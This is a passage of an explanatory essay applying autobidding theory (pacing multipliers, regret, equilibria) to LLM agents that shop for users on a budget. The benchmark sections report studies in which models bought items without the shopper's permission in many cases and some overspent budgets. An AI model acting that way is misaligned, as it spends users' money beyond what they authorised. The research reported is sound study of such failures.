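# Budget-constrained autobidding as a model for AI agents that bid and buy for users

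## From ad-bidding software to agents that spend a user's money

Autobidding is the use of software to bid in advertising auctions for an advertiser. When someone runs a search or opens a web page, the platform that sells the ad space holds an auction among the advertisers who want to appear there. There are too many of these auctions for a person to bid in each one, so the advertiser gives a program, called an autobidder, a goal (such as getting clicks) and a budget, and the program calculates the bids. Economists and computer scientists have developed theories about what happens when many autobidders, each with its own budget, bid against one another.

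In 2026, similar software reached ordinary consumers in the form of agents built on large language models, which take a request and a spending limit and then buy things for the user. The theory of autobidders might also describe markets full of these agents, but that depends on a series of assumptions about the agents, the markets and the people whose money is at stake.

### Advertisers, autobidders, auctions

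*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) describes autobidding as three layers. At the top, an advertiser gives aggregate instructions, such as a budget, a maximum bid or both. In the middle, the autobidder enters many auctions and adjusts its bids as results come in, trying to get the most value the instructions allow. At the bottom, a separate auction for each impression (one showing of one ad) decides who gets it and at what price. For the advertiser, the two lower layers work as a single system that takes a budget and returns clicks and a bill. Advertisers can also choose their budgets strategically, based on what they expect rivals to choose.

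*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey written at Google, lists a few standard forms for an advertiser's instructions. In the oldest, the advertiser names some keywords and a daily budget and asks for as many clicks as possible. In a newer form, the advertiser asks for as many sales or sign-ups as possible, provided that their average cost stays below a target. A third generalises this by counting what each sale is worth. It sets a return-on-spend constraint, which requires total value to be at least a set multiple of total payment. In every case the autobidder uses machine learning to predict how likely an impression is to produce a click or a sale, since that likelihood determines what the impression is worth. Some autobidders belong to the platform that runs the auctions, others to outside firms.

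*Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) cites an estimate that autobidders already manage more than 80% of online advertising traffic. More marketers also seem to be using outside firms' bidding software. *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that use of third-party AI bidding rose from 42% to 50% in a survey of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries by the ad-measurement company DoubleVerify.

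The theory might apply outside advertising because an autobidder's problem resembles shopping on a budget. Aggarwal and colleagues at one point suppose that the autobidder knows in advance every impression that will come up and what each will cost. It then only has to choose which impressions to buy to get the most out of its budget. Bidding is a way to make those same purchases without knowing the impressions and prices ahead of time. Someone who gives an agent $200 and tells it what they want gives it much the same problem. The agent then acts for the user in a market, which may be an online shop, an ad platform, an auction site or another agent that sells.

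### What buying agents do in late 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can find goods and pay for them, on 8 September 2026. Amazon began blocking Muse 12 days later, saying it broke the site's terms of service (International Business Times, *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents*, 2026). Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse (Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026). OpenAI released its own always-on agents, Dots, the same month. On 21 October Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which works in the background across a user's apps and can buy things online with the user's approval.

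On that same day, Walmart announced "Agent Profiles" in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), a customer registers each agent as a separate profile in her account, then either approves every purchase or lets the agent buy on its own up to a limit she sets, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The limit is also nearly the same as the budget constraint in autobidding theory. Other retailers fall somewhere in between. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout.

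Muse had more than 10 million downloads by late October, all in the United States and Canada. But the analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace for *AI shopping agents are shifting the retail advertising landscape* (2026) that most shoppers still use AI to find products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves. The same report raises the possibility of auctions in which sellers bid for a place among an agent's options or compete to offer it the lowest price.

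Firms that buy advertising are about as cautious, although the tools exist. On 29 September 2026 Amazon presented an expanded Amazon Ads Agent. *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos* (Shields, 2026) describes a new campaign type in which the advertiser supplies products, creative material and a budget, and Amazon's AI decides everything about execution. Industry groups have published competing protocols that let a buyer's agent find ad space and set up a campaign with a seller's agent. But according to *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026), nearly every advertising deployment up to August 2026 either made recommendations or waited for a person's approval before acting. For example, campaigns that agents create through X's tools start out paused. MediaPost found in *Advertisers Love AI Until It Reaches For The Budget* (2026) that marketers are happy to have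 AI analyse results and draft ads, but are much less comfortable letting it control budgets or adjust bids unsupervised.

An ad auction has to finish within about 100 milliseconds, which leaves a language model little time to reason about each bid. One likely arrangement therefore adds a fourth layer, with the agent planning the campaign and dividing up the budget while a conventional autobidder beneath it places the bids. Purchases in a shop have no such time limit, so the agent can make each decision itself.

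### Auctions, private values, equilibrium and regret

Two auction formats recur in the theory, and both give the item to the highest bidder. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. In a second-price (or Vickrey) auction, she pays the second-highest bid. Advertising has been moving from second-price to first-price auctions. Google switched its ad exchange in 2019, and Twitter followed for mobile apps in 2020.

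Most of the theory also assumes private values, which means that each bidder has her own value for the item and would not revise it if she learned what the others thought. That is reasonable for a sandwich but not for an oilfield, where a rival's low bid may be evidence of how much oil there is.

Suppose a bidder with a private value of $10 is a utility maximiser, meaning that she wants the most value minus payment, and has no budget limit. In a second-price auction she should bid exactly $10, whatever anyone else does. If she wins, she pays the highest rival bid, p, so she wants to win when p is below $10 and lose when it is above. A bid of $10 achieves both. Raising her bid to $12 changes the result only if p is between $10 and $12, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her. Lowering it to $8 changes the result only if p is between $8 and $10, and then she misses a bargain. Her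 bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. Economists call an auction *truthful* when bidding one's real value is optimal in this way. An ordinary price tag has the same property, as long as the shop cannot tell what the customer would have been willing to pay.

In a first-price auction, a bidder who values an item at $10 gains nothing by winning it with a bid of $10. To profit, she has to shade her bid, which lowers her chance of winning but increases her profit if she wins. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of small reasoning models as bidders, expresses this trade-off as p̂(b) × (v − b), where p̂(b) is the estimated probability that a bid of b wins and v is the item's value to the bidder. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, a bid of b wins with probability b/10. Expected profit is then b(10 − b)/10,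 which is greatest at b = $5.

Each bidder's best bid now depends on how the others bid. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per bidder, such that nobody could do better by changing only her own. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and each bids half her value. Each then faces a rival bid that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $5. A bid of b up to $5 wins with probability b/5, so a bidder with value v expects a profit of (b/5)(v − b), which is highest when b = v/2. Bidding half her value is therefore each bidder's best reply, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The definition doesn't explain how two bidders who started out bidding differently would come to bid this way.

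Even in second-price auctions, bidding truthfully can be a poor strategy for a bidder with a budget, because money spent in one auction is not available for the next. Suppose a bidder has $10 for three auctions in a row. The first item is worth $10 to her, and the top rival bid is $9. The other two are worth $8 each, and the top rival bid for each is $4. If she bids truthfully, she wins the first item, gains $1 and has only $1 left, so she loses the other two. If she instead bids three-quarters of her value each time, she loses the first item, wins the other two for a total of $8 and gains $8.

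The $7 difference between those outcomes is her regret, the gap between what a bidder got and the best she could have got in hindsight. No bidder can expect zero regret, since the prices become known only afterwards. Theorists look for a bidding rule whose regret grows more slowly than the number of auctions. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, prove for their own budgeted bidder that regret over T auctions grows no faster than the square root of T. Over 10,000 auctions, regret is then at most some constant times 100, so the average loss per auction is at most a hundredth of that constant.

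### Who else uses the model

The theory was developed for advertising, but several groups have applied it to other problems. Harris and colleagues use it for users who bid to have a language model answer their requests sooner. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), language-model agents bid for the right to carry out the next step of a shared task. A small neural network attached to each agent learns how far below its estimated value to bid in first-price auctions, while in second-price auctions every agent bids its full estimated value.

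Other papers apply the autobidding model to settings without real money. *Online Resource Sharing* (2025) considers several parties who compete for one resource over repeated rounds. Each party starts with a stock of artificial credits, and the highest bidder in each round gets the resource and pays their bid in credits. The model assumes that bidders place no value on unspent money. That assumption needs some defending when the money is dollars, but it holds by construction here because the credits have no other use.

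*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) applies a similar idea to dividing resources fairly. It starts from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's proposal that a fair division is one that people would reach in an auction they entered with equal means. If every user's agent received the same amount of a virtual currency, the agents would have equal purchasing power when bidding for scarce things, such as priority in a queue or access to a specialised tool. Ideally, each agent's bid would reflect how strongly its user wanted the thing.

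Researchers adopt the budget model for different reasons. One is fairness, because a designer can give users equal influence by giving them equal budgets. Another is convenience. Harris and colleagues' bidder needs no model of future demand or competing bids, and Feng and colleagues value autobidding as a simple way for people with complicated preferences to take part in the market. Anyone who adopts the model can also use the theorems already proved about it.

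### The argument for carrying the theory over

Nobody has to accept the whole theory at once, and it is easier to test in pieces. The full argument has seven premises.

1. **The agent maximises value within a budget.** It tries to get the most total value it can without overspending, and it gives unspent money no worth. In the language of the theory it is a value maximiser.
2. **Purchases are many, small and separable, so one multiplier suffices.** No single purchase uses up much of the budget, and what one item is worth does not depend on which others the agent buys. The agent can then scale all its values by the same number, its pacing multiplier, to get its bids, as the bidder above did with three-quarters.
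3. **Agents that all do this settle at an equilibrium.** Their multipliers stop moving at a point where every budget is respected and no agent with money left is bidding below value.
4. **That equilibrium is efficient in a sense users care about.** Theorists usually measure efficiency by liquid welfare, which adds up the value each bidder receives but counts no bidder's value beyond her budget.
5. **Users instruct their agents honestly, and the agents are loyal.** A user gains nothing by misstating her budget or her goal, and her agent picks, among the actions open to it, the one that is best for her.
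6. **Agents know the values and see the offers.** An agent can tell what each item is worth to its user and what is for sale at what price.
7. **Agents compute their bids correctly.** Given the values, the budget and the rule, the agent arrives at the bid that the rule prescribes.

If all seven hold, the results about budgeted autobidders apply to markets of AI agents, and users can expect roughly the outcomes that the theorems guarantee for advertisers.

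Much of the theory remains useful even if some of these assumptions fail, depending on what it is used for. A user who only wants her agent to spend $200 sensibly doesn't need claims about equilibrium. A regulator who wants to know whether a market full of agents wastes resources needs nearly all of the assumptions to hold. For example, a proof that equilibria are efficient doesn't help the regulator if the agents never reach one.

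The last two premises hardly come up in work on autobidders. A forecasting model supplies the value of an impression as a number, and the bid under the pacing rule is that number times a multiplier, which ordinary code computes correctly. A language model, by contrast, has to work out what its user wants from a few sentences of instruction, and it may do the arithmetic in prose.

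## What the agent maximises: value within a budget, or value minus cost

The first premise is that the agent is a value maximiser, with no use for unspent money. Many autobidders work this way. Whether an agent that shops for a person should do the same depends on what would happen to any unspent money and what the person meant by setting a budget.

### The general bidding problem

Aggarwal and colleagues set out one problem that covers most kinds of bidder. The bidder buys whatever maximises

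total value − λ × total payment

subject to two constraints:

total payment ≤ B

total value ≥ τ × total payment

B is the budget, and τ (tau) is the target in the return-on-spend constraint. λ (lambda), a number from 0 to 1, sets how heavily payments count against value. When λ is 0, payments matter only through the constraints, and the bidder is a value maximiser. When λ is 1, each dollar spent offsets a dollar of value, and the bidder is a utility maximiser. Setting τ = 0 removes the return-on-spend constraint, and setting B = ∞ removes the budget constraint.

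The choice of λ also affects what the advertiser has to know. A value maximiser whose sole constraint is a budget needs only relative values. An advertiser can tell it that a sale is worth five sign-ups without putting a dollar figure on either, because doubling every value would not change which purchases are best. If λ is above 0, the bidder subtracts spending from value, so the values have to be in money too. Aggarwal and colleagues note that advertisers can find it difficult to state values this way.

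### A worked example

Suppose a user gives her agent a budget of $100 to furnish a room, and a shop sells three things she would like. The value of each is the most she would pay for it.

| Item | Value | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | $60 | $20 | $40 |
| Rug | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| Mirror | $30 | $40 | −$10 |

A value maximiser buys all three, spending the whole $100 on goods worth $140, for a surplus of $40. A utility maximiser buys only the lamp and the rug. It spends $60 on goods worth $110, for a surplus of $50, and returns the other $40. The value maximiser's choice makes sense if unspent money is worth nothing, because a mirror worth $30 is then better than the $40 left over.

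A return-on-spend target of 1 doesn't prevent this, because it requires the agent to get at least a dollar of value per dollar spent in total, not on each item. The three items together are worth $140 and cost $100, so they meet the target, and the bargain on the lamp covers the loss on the mirror. A target of 1.5 would block the mirror, because $140 is less than 1.5 times $100. But the right target depends on everything else in the basket. If the lamp had been worth $80, the total value would have been $160, and the agent could still have bought the mirror with a target of 1.5.

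Aggarwal and colleagues also describe a stricter version of the constraint, which applies to each purchase separately. At a target of 1, it rules out the mirror but still doesn't turn a value maximiser into a utility maximiser. Suppose the agent has $100 and can buy either a chair worth $100 for $95 or a stool worth $60 for $20. Both purchases satisfy the constraint, because each item is worth more than its price. The value maximiser picks the chair, which gains its user $5, although the stool would have gained her $40.

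With a tight budget, the two kinds of bidder often behave identically. If the user had offered $60, both would have bought the lamp and the rug. The same holds when purchases are many and small. A value maximiser short of money should start with the goods that offer the most value per dollar. A utility maximiser should start with those that offer the most surplus per dollar, which is value per dollar minus one, so it ranks the goods in the same order. But the utility maximiser stops once a dollar no longer buys a dollar's worth of value, while the value maximiser continues until the money runs out. The first premise is therefore harmless when the budget runs out while some goods are still worth more than they cost.

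### Why value maximisation suits advertisers

In many firms, one department sets the budget for a campaign and another spends it. The second department gets no credit for returning unspent money. Aggarwal and colleagues give this as an informal explanation for value-maximising autobidders. They suggest that because the two departments have slightly different aims, the one that sets the budget limits its risk by setting a clear goal and clear constraints.

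Fadaei and Bichler (2016), in *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders*, give an example from radio spectrum auctions. A multinational telecoms company works out what each package of licences would be worth to it and gives its national subsidiary an allowance for each package. The subsidiary could never have raised the money itself and cannot keep what it doesn't spend. Its bidding team treats the allowance like a sunk cost and aims to win the best package the allowance covers.

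Google offers this objective as a bidding strategy. Its *About Maximize conversions bidding* explains that the strategy "will try to fully spend your average daily budget", so an advertiser who sets a budget larger than she wants to spend can expect the software to spend it anyway.

The popularity of such software is weak evidence about what advertisers want, though, because even an advertiser who cares only about profit can have a reason to use it. Aggarwal and colleagues report that a utility-maximising advertiser does better with an autobidder that works to an average target than with one that weighs the gain and cost of each extra purchase, if the platform can change the rules after seeing the bids, for instance by raising the minimum price.

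Fadaei and Bichler argue that value maximisation describes consumers too. People often set a budget for a car or a house and then look for the best one they can get, and the textbook consumer also maximises value within a budget. But the textbook budget is the consumer's entire income, and the goods include everything she could ever use it for, so she gains nothing by leaving money unspent. An agent's $100 budget is only a small part of its user's money, and if the agent leaves $40 unspent, she can spend it on something else, such as groceries.

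### What a user may mean by a budget

Sometimes unspent money is worth nothing to the user. She might have a gift card that expires on Friday, or an equipment allowance from her employer that she cannot carry over to next year. Artificial credits are the purest case. In these cases λ = 0 is correct, and the agent should buy the mirror.

More often the budget is a hard cap, and the user would be glad to spend less. Walmart's limits for shopping agents work like this. A value-maximising agent then serves the user poorly, because it gives no weight to saving money.

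Current models generally respect price caps but do little to save money below them. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested sixteen models in October 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model saw a single product with the shopper's history and price ceiling, and decided whether to buy it, ask her first or leave it. With neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought the product in 91% to 99% of cases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the ceiling. At 120% of the ceiling, they almost never did. Under one of the more cautious instructions, price had more effect, and the models bought clothing 72% of the time at the lowest price and 49% of the time near the ceiling.

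The flat response below the ceiling is what λ = 0 would produce, but a utility maximiser would respond the same way if it took the ceiling to be what the product is worth to the shopper, since any lower price would leave her a surplus. That explanation is less plausible because the models still bought the product 89% of the time when it was a poor match for the shopper's taste, and so presumably worth much less to her. Fifteen people who judged the same cases as if they were the shopper would have allowed an automatic purchase only 29% of the time.

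A budget can also be a target. Someone who asks for a dinner for "around $60" may be disappointed by a $35 one. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, August 2026), developed at the Chinese retailer JD.com, tests how agents handle such requests. It has 291 tasks in a simulated shop and takeaway service, each calling for several items that go together and supplying a handful of coupons. The budget is a maximum in 100 tasks, an approximate figure in 88 and an explicit range in 103. To define "about" a given amount, Li and colleagues surveyed 35 people, whose median answers allowed 17% below and 13% above. The benchmark accepts roughly 15% either way, with some rounding, so a request for "around 300 yuan" might allow 250 to 350.

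The evaluation covered eleven models, each with and without extended reasoning, for 22 configurations in total: GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M3, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. The final bill was within budget in 85% of tasks with a maximum budget and 87% of those with a budget range, but in only 49% of those with an approximate budget. In 36% of the tasks with an approximate budget, the agent spent too little.

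Li and colleagues suggest that agents read "around N" as a maximum. The results for explicit ranges support this, since agents can evidently reach a minimum when the request includes one. Users might not have minded the low bills, though. Li and colleagues count a low bill as a failure because it can mean lower quality or an incomplete basket, but the benchmark checks the basket's contents separately, and a user who got everything she asked for at 220 yuan might be delighted. If she does want to spend about 300, no value of λ between 0 and 1 represents that preference, so the optimisation problem needs a minimum payment as well as a maximum.

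The budget may instead be a hint about quality. A shopper who decides to spend about $500 on a television then looks only at televisions around that price, according to a BYU News account of research by Larson and Hamilton (2012). Their paper, *When Budgeting Backfires*, proposes that a salient price limit makes people evaluate price and quality separately. Differences in quality then seem larger, and shoppers can end up spending more than they would with no limit. The effect applies to budgets for a single product, not to a budget for a whole grocery trip.

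An agent that ignores price below the cap would make the same mistake, buying the best television under $500 even if a $350 one was nearly as good. But a user who says "$500" may mean that she wants a fairly good television, and an agent that ignored this might buy her a $200 set that she finds too basic. In that case, the agent can infer something about her values from the number, but little about how much she is willing to lose.

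People also break their own budgets. *The influence of budgets on consumer spending*, by Lukas and Howard, used data from a British personal finance app, a field experiment at a Canadian credit union and spending diaries kept by American consumers, and found that compliance was generally weak. By contrast, the models in the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues almost never went over the limit. Some users will want an agent that keeps to a budget more strictly than they do, but others will have named a limit of $100 without much thought and would happily pay $105 for the right thing.

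### Goods worth having only together

The general problem adds up the values of separate purchases, which can misstate what a basket is worth, whatever λ is. A second kettle, for example, adds little to the value of the first. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025) write in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* that all the earlier autobidding research they know of assumed additive values, meaning that a basket is worth the sum of its items. They extend the theory to a broader class called fractionally subadditive values. Values in this class can be described by a set of lists, each of which assigns a number to every item, and a basket is worth its total on whichever list makes that total highest. The class includes every case of diminishing returns, such as the second kettle.

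It still leaves out goods that are useful only together. Suppose a tent and its poles are worth $100 together and nothing apart. Some list must then total $100 for the pair, so it assigns at least $50 to one of them. That item would then be worth at least $50 on its own, which contradicts the assumption that it is worth nothing.

The problem is worst in auctions. An agent with $100 might win the tent for $60 and then see the poles sell for $50, which is more than it has left, so the tent is useless. In a shop with fixed prices, the agent can check the whole basket before it pays, but in an auction it would need to bid on the tent and poles as a package. Fadaei and Bichler study auctions that allow this. The agent can still maximise value within a budget in these auctions, but it may need a separate value for every possible package, and 20 items make more than a million packages.

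This kind of purchase is also hard for language models. In the tests by Li and colleagues, agents failed most often on requirements about how items fit together, such as accessories that had to suit a particular phone. Agents missed a fairly small share of requirements, which rose only from about 4.8% to 6.6% as tasks included more of them. But a single mistake can make the whole basket unsuitable. If an agent has a 5% chance of missing each of ten independent requirements, about 40% of its baskets will contain a mistake. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, succeeded completely on 61.2% of tasks, although errors with coupons and in reporting the bill also counted as failures.

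### Do agents respond to a larger budget?

A value maximiser should use extra money whenever it can buy something helpful, while a utility maximiser should change its behaviour only if the old budget was preventing a worthwhile purchase. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, August 2026) tests this response in agents that buy information. It has 304 tasks, most of them questions that an agent answers using priced tools. A keyword search costs 18 units, reading a document costs 22 and a deep research tool costs 260. The score rewards a correct answer, subtracts λ times the amount spent and applies an infinite penalty for going over budget, so the ideal agent is close to a utility maximiser with a hard cap.

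Wu and colleagues first gave GPT-5.4 a set of 115 questions that it could answer only with deep research. The whole deep research process cost about 322 units. With a budget of 202 units, the model could not afford deep research and never used it. With 370 units it could, but it bought the research for only one question, and with 644 units for only three. In most runs it used no tools.

The next test used 72 questions that a cheap search was enough to answer, with budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all spent more as the budget grew. Gemini's average spending rose from 116 units to 248, and the share of questions on which it used deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4%, although it never needed the tool. With the smallest budget, Gemini and Sonnet both overspent on average.

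Gemini's behaviour on the cheap questions is roughly what λ = 0 predicts for an agent unsure of its answer, because if unspent money has no value, the agent loses nothing by buying a second opinion. GPT-5.4 is harder to fit, because a high λ could explain why it refused to pay for research, but not why its spending on the cheap questions rose with the budget when 90 units already covered the search it needed. It kept its costs down mostly by giving up or answering early.

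These were single runs with made-up units of cost, and all three models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Wu and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but did not record their priced choices, so those results don't show how the newer models respond to a budget. For the three older models, a theorist could not safely predict spending from the budget with any fixed λ.

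### Giving unspent money a price

A defender of the theory can reply that λ can lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can set it to the fraction of face value that leftover money is worth to the user. Suppose the shop in the furnishing example returns unspent money as store credit, and the user values a dollar of credit at 60 cents. Then λ is 0.6, spending $40 on the mirror costs her the equivalent of $24, and a mirror worth $30 to her is a good purchase. The agent should buy it whenever λ is below 0.75.

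This hybrid objective fits the existing theory well. In truthful auctions it changes the size of the pacing multiplier but not the form of the bidding rule, and Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove efficiency guarantees for markets whose bidders have different values of λ. With this objective, the first premise also holds for a user who sets a cap but would like to keep some of the money.

The drawback is that the user has to reveal more. She must give her values in dollars, which a pure value maximiser doesn't need, and she must somehow communicate λ. The agent could ask whether she would rather have the mirror or the $40. If she prefers the $40, then λ is above 0.75, provided the agent is right that the mirror is worth $30 to her.

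Even one number may be too simple to describe a user's preferences. Feng and colleagues allow for advertisers who find each further dollar more painful to spend and value each further click less. A soft budget is one example, because spending becomes more painful as the total rises above the intended amount. To describe such preferences fully, a user would have to give her agent two curves, one for value and one for the pain of spending.

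She could also keep the simple value maximiser and choose her budget more carefully, as the advertisers in the model by Feng and colleagues do. With a budget of $60, the agent would have bought the lamp and the rug but not the mirror. But to choose that budget, she would have needed to know roughly what was for sale and at what price, and finding that out is much of why she wanted the agent.

The agent could also learn from her choices. Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each of their fifteen participants on that person's judgements about when an agent may buy without asking. After 30 to 40 judgements, the model predicted the rest with a median accuracy of 79%. Permission depends on more than λ, but price was among the factors on which participants agreed least. The learning did not carry over between kinds of purchase. For one participant who judged every case,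 a model trained on clothing or on hotels was right 83% to 91% of the time within its own category but only about 31% of the time in the other.

An agent must also act on this information. Shimizu and colleagues turned each participant's judgements into a short list of rules, such as asking for confirmation before buying a non-returnable item, and added the list to the agents' instructions. In cases where the participant had not authorised an automatic purchase, the sixteen models bought 39% to 87% of the time without the rules and 11% to 48% of the time with them.

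## One multiplier for every bid: how pacing spends a budget

A bidder with an objective and a budget still needs a rule for turning values into bids. According to the second premise, the bidder needs only one number, its pacing multiplier. It multiplies every value by this number and bids the result. The rule follows from a short derivation, which also shows when the rule fails.

### Where the multiplier comes from

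Suppose a utility maximiser with a budget of B knows in advance the price p of every item that will come up, as well as its value v to her. She wants to choose the items that

maximise the sum of (v − p), subject to the sum of p ≤ B

If she could buy fractions of items, this would be a linear program. Every linear program is paired with another, called its dual, which puts a price on each constraint. The only constraint here is the budget, and its price is α (alpha).

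To see what α does, imagine that someone gives the bidder a lump sum of αB and then charges her an extra α for every dollar she spends. If she stays within budget, the charges come to at most αB, so the arrangement cannot leave her worse off. Now let her forget the budget and buy every item worth more than its price with the surcharge, (1 + α)p. Her surplus is then

αB + the sum over all items of max(0, v − (1 + α)p)

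No selection within the budget can have a surplus above this figure, whatever α is. The dual problem is to find the α that minimizes the figure, and the minimum equals the largest surplus the linear program allows.

An item passes the surcharge test when p is below v/(1 + α). In a second-price auction, p is the top rival bid, which the bidder doesn't know. She can still apply the test by bidding v/(1 + α), because she then wins exactly when p is lower. Her pacing multiplier is therefore 1/(1 + α). Aggarwal and colleagues state the general result that in any truthful auction, a bidder who knows the right α and bids this way does as well as the linear program's best selection.

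α is also what one more dollar of budget would be worth to her, in surplus. Spending a dollar costs her the dollar itself plus the surplus it could have earned elsewhere, which is why she divides by 1 + α. If she has more money than she can usefully spend, α is zero and she bids her full values.

Suppose she has $50 and sets her multiplier at 0.7.

| Item | Value | Top rival bid | Her bid | Result |
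|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60 | $20 | $42 | Wins |
| Second | $45 | $30 | $31.50 | Wins |
| Third | $50 | $40 | $35 | Loses |

She spends exactly $50 and gains a surplus of $55. Any multiplier from two-thirds to just under 0.8 would have given the same result, which corresponds to an α between 0.25 and 0.5. For any α in that range, the upper bound is $55, so no selection could have done better. One more dollar would have bought a fortieth of the third item and added 25 cents of surplus, while one dollar less would have meant giving up a thirtieth of the second and losing 50 cents.

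With the right multiplier, the items' order of arrival doesn't matter, but a truthful bidder would gain only $10 if the third item came first.

A value maximiser uses nearly the same formula. It bids v/α, where α is now the extra value that another dollar would buy, and a bidder with an intermediate objective bids v/(λ + α). In the example, all of them would use the same range of multipliers. When the budget is generous, though, a value maximiser's multiplier can exceed 1. To win the $30 mirror from the furnishing example at a price of $40, it must bid at least four-thirds of the mirror's value. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a version that caps the multiplier at 1, so the bidder never pays more for an item than it is worth.

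Adding a return-on-spend constraint changes the size of the multiplier, but the bidder still needs only one. Adjusting it is the difficult part. Aggarwal and colleagues report that when separate programs manage the budget and the return target without coordinating, the bidder can perform poorly and break its constraints. A little coordination largely fixes this.

### Finding the multiplier during the campaign

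The right α depends on items and prices that the bidder hasn't seen yet. Balseiro and Gur's *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (2019) introduced a family of rules, called adaptive pacing, that find it by trial and error. The standard version has four steps:

1. Divide the budget by T, the number of auctions, to get a target spend per auction. Start with α = 0.
2. When an item comes up, bid its value divided by 1 + α, or the remaining budget if that is less.
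3. After the auction, add η × (payment − target) to α. If the result is negative, set α to zero.
4. Repeat until the auctions or the money run out.

η (eta) is the step size, usually set at about 1/√T. Suppose a bidder has $100 for 100 auctions, so that her target is $1 and η is 0.1. The first item is worth $3 to her, and she wins it for $2. She is $1 over target, so α rises to 0.1, and if the next item is also worth $3 she bids $2.73. If she loses that one, she pays nothing, ends up $1 under target, and α returns to zero.

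In this version of the method, a cheap win raises the next bid, as a loss does. If the bidder had paid 50 cents for an item when α was 0.1, α would have dropped to 0.05. The summary in *Where the Bidding Never Stops* (Simmons, 2019), to bid lower after a win and higher after a loss, is therefore nearly right but leaves out cheap wins. The rule needs no information about rivals beyond the bidder's own payments.

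In a stable market, where each auction's value and top rival bid are drawn from the same unknown probability distribution, independently of earlier auctions, the regret of adaptive pacing grows no faster than the square root of T. The original proof also required the dual problem to be smooth and strongly curved, and the value and the rival bid within an auction to be unrelated. That last condition is implausible in advertising, where a viewer who is likely to buy something attracts high bids from everyone.

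*Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (Lu, Balseiro and Mirrokni, 2020) proves the same bound without either condition. The proof still assumes a stable market, bounded values and payments, and a budget that grows in proportion to the number of auctions. It first shows that the money cannot run out much too early, because overspending raises α and so lowers later bids. It then shows that until the money runs out, the bidder's surplus stays close to the upper bound from the dual. No bidder can improve on the square root in general, because for any T there are markets where even a bidder who knows the distribution has regret of that order.

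The guarantee means little for a short shopping list. Suppose no item costs more than ten times the target spend per auction. With the constants Lu and colleagues give for the simplest version of the rule, the bound on regret is larger than the most the bidder could gain unless there are at least about 830 auctions. Pacing might do well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for a user whose agent makes a dozen purchases.

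In an unstable market, no rule can guarantee small regret, and adaptive pacing guarantees only a fraction of the best result in hindsight. If the most valuable item is worth ten times the target spend, that fraction is a tenth. Aggarwal and colleagues also describe an older rule whose guarantee depends on how much the value per dollar varies. If the best purchases offer 20 times as much value per dollar as the worst, that rule guarantees about a quarter of the best result, provided every payment is small relative to the budget.

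### A purchase too large for the rule

That last condition matters for pacing in general. Suppose a bidder has $60. The first item is worth $60 to her, and the top rival bid is $20. The second is worth $100, and the top rival bid is $60. To win the second item she needs a multiplier of at least 0.6, but any multiplier that high also wins the first item, which leaves her with $40, too little to pay for the second. With a lower multiplier, she loses the second item. Pacing therefore gets her at most $60 of value, while skipping the first item and buying the second would have gotten her $100.

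A utility maximiser wouldn't mind, because each item gives a surplus of $40. But if the second item had been worth $110, she would have lost $10 of surplus as well. If the expensive item had come first, a multiplier of 0.6 would have won it and left no money for the other, so she would have got the right result by luck.

The rule fails here because the linear program allows fractions. The best fractional plan is to buy items in order of value per dollar until the money runs out, splitting the last one if necessary. Here that means buying all of the first item and two-thirds of the second. No auction sells two-thirds of an item, so pacing can lose up to the full value of the split item. For someone with $60, that loss hardly matters when each item costs 60 cents, but it can be most of what she wanted when one item costs $60.

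Theorists call the missing condition the small-bids assumption, which requires each payment to be small relative to the budget. Advertising satisfies it easily, since a single impression can cost a fraction of a penny. A weekly grocery budget might satisfy it too, but a budget for furnishing a room does not.

An agent in a shop often has a simpler solution than pacing. If it can see both prices, it can compare the possible baskets and buy the $100 item. Pacing also works with price tags, where the agent buys anything priced below v/(1 + α), but it is useful when opportunities arrive one at a time and later prices are unknown, as with auctions, limited offers or second-hand goods. An agent that expects one large purchase among many small ones could set aside money for it and pace the rest of its budget, though it would have to guess the amount.

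### First-price auctions

The argument for a single multiplier also relied on the bid not affecting the price. In a first-price auction it does. A bidder with a budget should then choose the bid b that maximises

p̂(b) × (v − (1 + α)b)

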